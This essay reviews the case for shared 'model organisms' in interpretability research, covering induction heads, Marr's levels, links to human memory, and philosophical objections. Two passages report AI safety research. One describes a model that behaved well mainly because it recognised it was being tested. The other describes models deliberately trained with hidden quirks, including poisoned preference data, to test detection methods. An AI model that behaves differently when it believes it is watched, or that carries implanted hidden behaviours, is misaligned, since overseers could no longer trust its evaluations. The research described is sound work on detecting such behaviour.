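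## The argument for a few shared model systems studied at several levels

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that interpretability researchers had no consensus on which networks to use as model organisms, the role fruit flies play in biology. They wrote that a good model organism should be open source, cheap and easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems and phenomena. Researchers should also be able to repeat its training on public data and compare several versions trained from different random seeds.

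Sharkey and colleagues want shared networks mainly because explanations would be easier to check. Neuroscientists who want to image a certain type of neuron in mice, for example, can use earlier work to choose which proteins to label. A team studying a familiar network could similarly compare its results with known circuits and reuse existing tools, and would be more likely to notice when a convincing explanation is wrong.

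A separate proposal concerns how to study a network once researchers have chosen it. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue for explaining networks at several of Marr's levels, as many neuroscientists try to do with brains. Together, the two proposals lead to the following argument:

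1. Explaining even a small network takes a lot of work, and a convincing explanation can still be wrong.
2. Researchers who study the same network can check one another's explanations and share tools and data.
3. Some of what they learn also holds in other networks.
4. What carries over is often the problem or the algorithm, not the exact parts, so researchers need to describe a network at more than one level to know what to look for elsewhere.

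Researchers should therefore agree on a few networks, study each of them at several levels, and test the findings in other networks.

The history of the induction circuit supports the first two premises. Elhage and colleagues described the circuit in one two-layer network, and later researchers found the simple account incomplete while studying a different one. It is hard to tell how much of the discrepancy came from the explanation and how much from the change of network.

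Sharing a network also takes organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes work by Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, who attribute the success of species such as the fruit fly partly to stock centres, databases, steady funding and a habit of sharing materials. The equivalents in interpretability would be public weights and checkpoints, well-maintained software, and records of earlier findings about each network.

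Biologists can justify the third premise by common ancestry, but separately trained networks have no common ancestor. For language models, the justification is that most have similar architectures, learn to predict the next token, and train on text with similar statistics. These similarities explain why induction heads form early in so many transformers. Not every detail carries over, however, since models trained from different random seeds have the heads in different places.

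### Comparing the candidates

Sharkey and colleagues mention that researchers have used GPT-2 and a small transformer trained on modular addition as model organisms, but they think such networks meet only some of the criteria. The table adds three more candidates. The last, OLMo2-1B, is a newer language model with a billion parameters.

| Network | Ease of study | Training | Seeds | What it represents |
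|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer attention-only | Very easy, and the mathematics is mostly tractable | Each team has trained its own | Easy to add | Induction in its simplest form, without MLP layers |
| Modular addition | Very easy | Anyone can generate the data | Easy to add | One arithmetic task, no language |
| GPT-2 small | Easy, with 144 heads and several known circuits | Researchers mostly study the finished network | One released network | General text, in a design from 2019 |
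| Pythia | Easy to moderate, depending on size | Public text in a known order, with checkpoints | Nine for several smaller sizes | General text, over a wide range of sizes |
| OLMo2-1B | Moderate, with published code for several interpretability methods | Public data and training pipeline | Not established | General text, plus later training on preferred answers |

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network solves this with a method based on the Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. In simplified form, it treats each number as a rotation and gives a possible answer $c$ the score

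$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where $p$ is the number at which counting starts again. With $a$ = 9, $b$ = 5 and $p$ = 12, the score is highest at $c$ = 2, where the total rotation is exactly one full turn. The example is useful because the algorithm is precise and few people would have guessed it. But it provides little evidence about how a network handles text.

Pythia comes closest to meeting all the criteria. Its main weaknesses are that it has few checkpoints from the period when induction heads form and that it may be unusual in some respects. On one sample of web text, for example, the Pythia models' predictions improved less between the 50th and 500th tokens than those of other models. Pythia also lacks the later stages of training that turn a language model into an assistant. OLMo2-1B has had some of this training and its data are public, but the OLMo family's first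 checkpoint probably comes too late to show induction heads forming.

So no single network is enough. A two-layer network is best for working out an algorithm exactly, Pythia for comparing seeds and sizes, and a more recent model for studying behaviour that the others lack. Biologists make similar trade-offs when choosing an organism. One list of criteria has 20 entries, from ease of supply to potential for comparison with other species.

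### Why one level is not enough

An explanation at one of Marr's levels does not supply the others. In the cash register example that He and colleagues use, someone who knows only that the machine has gears could not say what it is for. Knowing only that it adds would not be enough to predict which fault will make it fail to carry a digit.

The levels also constrain one another. The problem narrows the possible algorithms, and the parts limit which algorithms the system can run. If the explanations at two levels are inconsistent, at least one needs revision. He et al. found that most interpretability research dealt with implementation and some with algorithms, while few researchers had examined the computational level.

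Vilas and colleagues make the related criticism that many studies find a component that affects a behaviour and treat its location as an explanation, without specifying what the component does. Their example is factual recall. Researchers had traced facts to the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work showed that locating a fact does not guarantee that editing that location will change the fact as intended.

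Vilas and colleagues sketch a fuller explanation. A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The problem is to supply the attribute given the other two. A possible algorithm raises the scores of everything associated with France, then of everything associated with "capital", and picks the attribute with the highest total. They add a level of primitives between the algorithm and its implementation. Primitives are the basic operations from which a network builds its algorithms. A primitive for this task could be a memory that returns stored information when its input matches a pattern, and either MLP or attention layers could implement it.

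*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks. The QK circuit of an induction head, for instance, is both a matrix of weights and the step that compares two tokens. Marr's levels are therefore more useful as a set of questions than as three categories for sorting every finding.

### Induction at three levels

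At the computational level, induction is a prediction problem. In its simplest form, the input is a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ whose last token has occurred before, and the output is

$$x_{j+1}, \qquad \text{where } j = \max\{\,i < n : x_i = x_n\,\}$$

In D A B C A, the last token is A, which previously occurred at position 2, so the output is the token at position 3, B. A full explanation at this level also requires knowing why solving the problem helps the network predict text. Names and phrases recur in ordinary text, and what followed them once often follows them again. This is consistent with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that induction heads failed to form when repeated tokens rarely had the same successor. If a token has had several successors, the problem is to estimate probabilities, as in the Markov chains.

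At the algorithmic level, the usual solution is match-and-copy, in which the network looks for a token that carries a record of the current token, then copies the token it finds. Pointer arithmetic is another solution. At the implementation level, a previous-token head and an induction head carry out match-and-copy, and the important weights are in the first head's OV circuit and the second head's QK and OV circuits.

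The algorithmic and architectural levels constrain each other. Match-and-copy needs a record of the previous token, so researchers can expect to find either a second layer or something like smeared keys. An architecture that keeps positional information out of the residual stream makes pointer arithmetic unlikely.

A finding at one level can also change the explanation at another. D'Angelo and colleagues showed that an induction head's attention to non-matching tokens can improve the prediction. That attention would count as an error if the problem were defined as retrieving one token.

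Separating the levels also shows which findings are likely to carry over to other networks. Networks trained from different seeds usually solve the same problem with the same algorithm, but their heads are in different places and use different directions in the residual stream. This is good support for the fourth premise, although networks can differ in their algorithms too. A shared component can also serve different purposes in different tasks. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects, later heads used the induction heads' output to locate a name, not to predict the next token. In Vilas and colleagues' terms, match-and-copy is therefore better described as a primitive than as a complete algorithm.

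### Induction heads and human memory

Describing induction as an algorithm lets researchers compare transformers with people. In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often one that came after it than before it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with an influential model of this pattern, the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model.

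CMR has a context vector that drifts as each word arrives:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}}$$

Here $t_i^{\text{in}}$ is the context associated with word $i$, $\beta$ sets how far the word shifts the current context, and $\rho$ keeps the context vector's length at 1. The model links every word to the context just before it. When a word appears again, it brings back some of that context, and the model recalls words linked to similar contexts.

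Suppose that each word has its own context, unrelated to the others, and that $\beta$ is 0.7, which makes $\rho$ about 0.71. If "cat" appears again, it cues the next word in the list with a strength of 0.7, the one after that with 0.5, and the third with 0.36. If $\beta$ is 1, "cat" cues only the next word, and the model recites the list in order. "Cat" doesn't cue the words before it in either case. To do so, it must also bring back the context in which it originally appeared, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours on both sides.

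Ji-An and colleagues showed that these steps resemble a two-layer induction circuit. Bringing back a word's original context is like a first-layer head finding an earlier copy of a token and reading its position. Using that context to find the next word is like a second-layer head using the position as its query. This is Q-composition, the pointer-arithmetic version of induction. GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit mainly used K-composition, so the match with the circuits that language models learn is looser than the mathematics suggests.

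They also fitted CMR to the attention scores of heads in 12 models, including GPT-2, Pythia and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the 20 strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The fitted values of $\beta$ were in a similar range to those for people. But CMR also fitted a duplicate-token head well, though that head attends to the wrong place for induction, so a good fit does not show that a head is an induction head.

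In most of the models Ji-An and colleagues tested, loss fell less over the course of a text when they removed the 10 per cent of heads that best fitted CMR than when they removed random heads. They caution that other heads may compensate for the removed ones, and that some other property of the removed heads might explain the effect.

The models' predictions look less human than the attention scores of their heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* describes tests on four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers showed each model 500 words in random order, repeated the middle word, and averaged the next-word probabilities over 5,000 orders. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma strongly favoured the word that had followed the repeated word in the list, without the gradual decline on either side that people show. Llama showed almost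 no preference. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the probability of the following word was 4.3 per cent with one induction head removed and 1.4 per cent with 100 removed. The softmax may explain part of the contrast with Ji-An and colleagues' results, because it can turn a gradual slope in attention scores into a sharp peak.

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* compares the steps that people and transformers take. It examines a transformer's attention patterns on an in-context learning task and people's mouse movements on a comparable task. Both suggest that the learner first binds each item to its label and then searches the pairs, which is closer to match-and-copy than to pointer arithmetic. People and transformers therefore probably solve similar retrieval problems, but there is limited evidence that they use the same algorithm,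 and none that they implement it in similar ways.

### Is the induction head a mechanism?

Philosophers of science use the word "mechanism" more strictly than most interpretability researchers do. In an influential definition, Peter Machamer and colleagues described mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, the entities include the synapse and the neurotransmitter, and the activities include releasing and receiving the neurotransmitter.

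In *Making sense of transformer success*, Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025) argue that induction heads meet this definition. The entities are tokens, vectors, matrices and layers, and the activities are the operations that the matrices perform on the vectors. Together they lead from a repeated token to a prediction. The mechanism also has levels, since it consists of smaller mechanisms, prefix matching and copying.

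Angius and colleagues are more cautious about in-context learning. They discuss it as a possible mechanism sketch, a description that specifies some parts only by the role they have to play. This seems right, and later ablations leave a larger gap than their account suggests. They rely on Olsson and colleagues' evidence to link induction heads to in-context learning, but in large models many few-shot tasks depend more on function-vector heads. Although induction in a two-layer network is a mechanism in the strict sense, the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning is at best a sketch of one.

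### Small and old networks

The most obvious worry about shared networks is that they may teach researchers little about the models people use. Sharkey and colleagues warn that studying toy models, or simple tasks in larger ones, could encourage methods that fail in settings that matter for safety. Vilas and colleagues add that most researchers assume their strategies will scale. The problem is worse for networks than for animals because a language model can look outdated after a year or two, while fruit flies and people change very little over a few decades of research.

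Defenders can reply that a network need not represent others in every respect. Researchers can test each finding separately, as they did with induction heads, where they formed a precise hypothesis in small networks and tested it in larger ones. The account of copying held up in models with billions of parameters, but the broader claim about few-shot learning failed when researchers repeated ablations in models of increasing size.

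Using a current model does not solve the problem either. Llama and Mistral are similar in size but behaved very differently in the 500-word test, so a researcher who had studied only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

This reply works only for abilities that a small network has. Researchers cannot learn much about long chains of reasoning or the use of software tools from a two-layer transformer. The set of shared networks would have to include larger ones and change over time, and researchers would lose some of their accumulated knowledge and tools with each replacement.

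### Several explanations for one network

Vilas and colleagues point out that different mechanisms can produce the same observations, and concentrating research on one network does not ensure that only one explanation will fit. For example, match-and-copy and pointer arithmetic both predict that an induction head will attend to B in the sequence D A B C A. No test that measures only attention or output on such sequences can distinguish between them.

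Researchers need tests for which the explanations predict different results. They could patch the output of the previous-token head so that B's record of the preceding token is D instead of A. Under match-and-copy, the induction head should then stop attending to B, but under pointer arithmetic nothing should change, because the head finds position 3 without using the record. Vilas and colleagues call for severe tests, which would probably expose a proposed mechanism if it were wrong.

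A shared network makes such comparisons easier because rival teams can run them on the same weights. Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. Sharkey and colleagues describe tools that compile a simple program into a transformer's weights, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. If the method finds the wrong program, they have little reason to trust its results on other networks.

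Even so, some disagreements may remain, because two explanations can be equally accurate if one describes whole heads and the other describes directions in the residual stream. Choosing between them depends on which predicts more or is easier to apply to another network.

### The return on reverse engineering

A more practical objection is that researchers have already worked hard to understand networks in detail, with disappointing results. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team considers near-complete reverse engineering far out of reach. The obstacles it lists include self-repair, which makes ablations hard to interpret, and the growing complexity of models that use tools and act over many steps.

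The team now starts from a practical goal and chooses a proxy task, an objective test of progress towards that goal. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this awareness from the model's internal activity, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of the rest of the model. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features, did no better, although the field had put much of its effort into them.

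This is strong evidence that partial understanding can be useful, and it suggests that studying induction in detail is a slow route to safer models. But the argument for shared networks does not depend on explaining any network completely, because researchers looking for practical methods also need networks on which to compare them. Google DeepMind concedes that ambitious reverse engineering remains one bet among several and may succeed with more time.

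It also accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will alter a model's behaviour. Some circuit research already meets that standard. Wang and colleagues, for example, correctly predicted which sentences would confuse GPT-2 small.

The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how many researchers should do each kind of work. Sharkey and colleagues recommend model organisms but share the other side's concern that studying them may produce findings that are true but have no practical benefit. They advise the field to pursue scientific and engineering goals in parallel.

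### A field's blind spot

If researchers all study the same few networks, they may mistake those networks' peculiarities for general facts. If the field had settled on a network that adds positional information only to queries and keys, researchers could have studied it for years without finding pointer arithmetic, and might have concluded that all induction heads use K-composition.

Biologists have made the same complaint about their standard species, whose popularity can reinforce itself. An internal study by the US National Institutes of Health found that grant applications using model organisms succeeded at a higher rate than applications overall. The evidence that reliance on model organisms has narrowed biology is mixed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the journal *Genetics*, the share of articles on other species fell sharply after 1960, and by 2010 these articles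 were a quarter of the total but accounted for three quarters of the species diversity. But a survey of 817,239 publications across biology found that the share using model organisms fell from 26–28 per cent in the 1980s to 21–22 per cent in the 2010s.

Most interpretability research had already concentrated on three model families before anyone agreed on a standard. Researchers chose these models for convenience, so the field risks blind spots without getting the full benefits of shared data and several seeds. If researchers chose models deliberately, they could at least include ones that differ in important ways, such as how they represent position.

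Comparing transformers is also much easier than comparing species. A laboratory that studies mice needs new facilities and skills to work on squid, whereas a researcher can often run the same test on another transformer by changing a few lines of code. Journals and reviewers could therefore reasonably expect researchers who report a result from a shared network to test it in at least one unrelated network.

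Researchers can also miss heads because of the test they choose. The standard test on random tokens misses most concept induction heads, and running it on more networks would not fix this. Starting from the computational level helps, because someone who asks how a model copies meanings will look for heads that the standard test does not detect.

### Networks trained to misbehave

In AI safety, "model organism" often means a model that researchers have altered, either to show what the alteration does or to study a property it gives the model. *On model organisms*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes this work from the study of ordinary language models as a way to learn about language models in general. For example, researchers might train a model to deceive its users, then test whether an interpretability method detects the deception. They know what the method should find, which they rarely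 do with an ordinary model.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether such models make detection unrealistically easy. They built 61 models with harmless quirks, based on OLMo2-1B and a small model from Google's Gemma family. Some treated false claims about baking cakes as true, some favoured Italian food, and some mentioned submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They trained each quirk with seven methods, which they adjusted so that nearly all the models showed the quirk about equally often. Otherwise, a model might have been easier to interpret just because its quirk was stronger.

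Most of the methods added the quirk after the model's normal training, as researchers usually do. The most realistic method changed part of the data in one of OLMo's original training stages, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This was possible because OLMo's data and training pipeline are public, which illustrates why Sharkey and colleagues included public data among their criteria.

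The researchers then tried to uncover the quirks with four detection methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Success depended strongly on the training method, the quirk, the base model and how the researchers had generated the data. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk and the detection method. Quirks from the realistic method were often harder to find. They were generally much harder still to find in another 96 models, which had learned them from the answers of a model that already had the quirk.

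A high score on one of these altered models may therefore reflect how researchers made the model more than how well the detection method works. The models were small and their quirks harmless, so the results do not show how hard it would be to find real deception in a large model. But they show that a model organism with a known answer can still fail Sharkey and colleagues' criterion of being representative.

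### Language models as stand-ins for the brain

Other researchers use language models to learn about people. Trott, in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, compares this with neurophysiology, where researchers insert electrodes into rats' brains that they could not insert into people's brains for the same purpose. Researchers can record from a language model or remove one of its parts without surgery.

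A model can resemble the brain for the wrong reasons. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, gives the example of language models trained only on text, which can predict activity in brain regions that process the sounds of speech. The models represent word length, and longer written words usually have more sounds. When Toneva's team removed the information about word length from a model, the model could no longer predict the activity. Toneva therefore recommends treating language models as organisms to perturb and investigate, not as finished models of the brain. Her team also trains them further on brain recordings to make them more similar to the brain.

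In 2026, Philip Resnik raised a broader objection in reply to Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who had argued that language models can serve as model systems in linguistics. Resnik considers the claim clearly false at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the level of algorithms and problematic at the computational level. He accepts language models as tools but not as models of human cognition.

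The contravariance principle holds that hard problems have few good solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard problem are likely to resemble each other. Resnik doubts that this applies to language, partly because language breaks down into very different subproblems. A model and a person could then produce the same sentences by combining different solutions. In their response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that matching human behaviour does not by itself show a match in algorithms or implementation, and they take this as a reason for more research.

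The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar doubt from the philosopher Mahi Hardalupas, who argues that deep networks are closer to Krogh organisms. These are species, such as the squid with its large axon, that biologists choose because one problem is easy to study in them, not because they represent many other species. Using an induction head to study human memory fits that description fairly well. This doesn't count against using Pythia to learn about other transformers, which have far more in common with it than a brain does.
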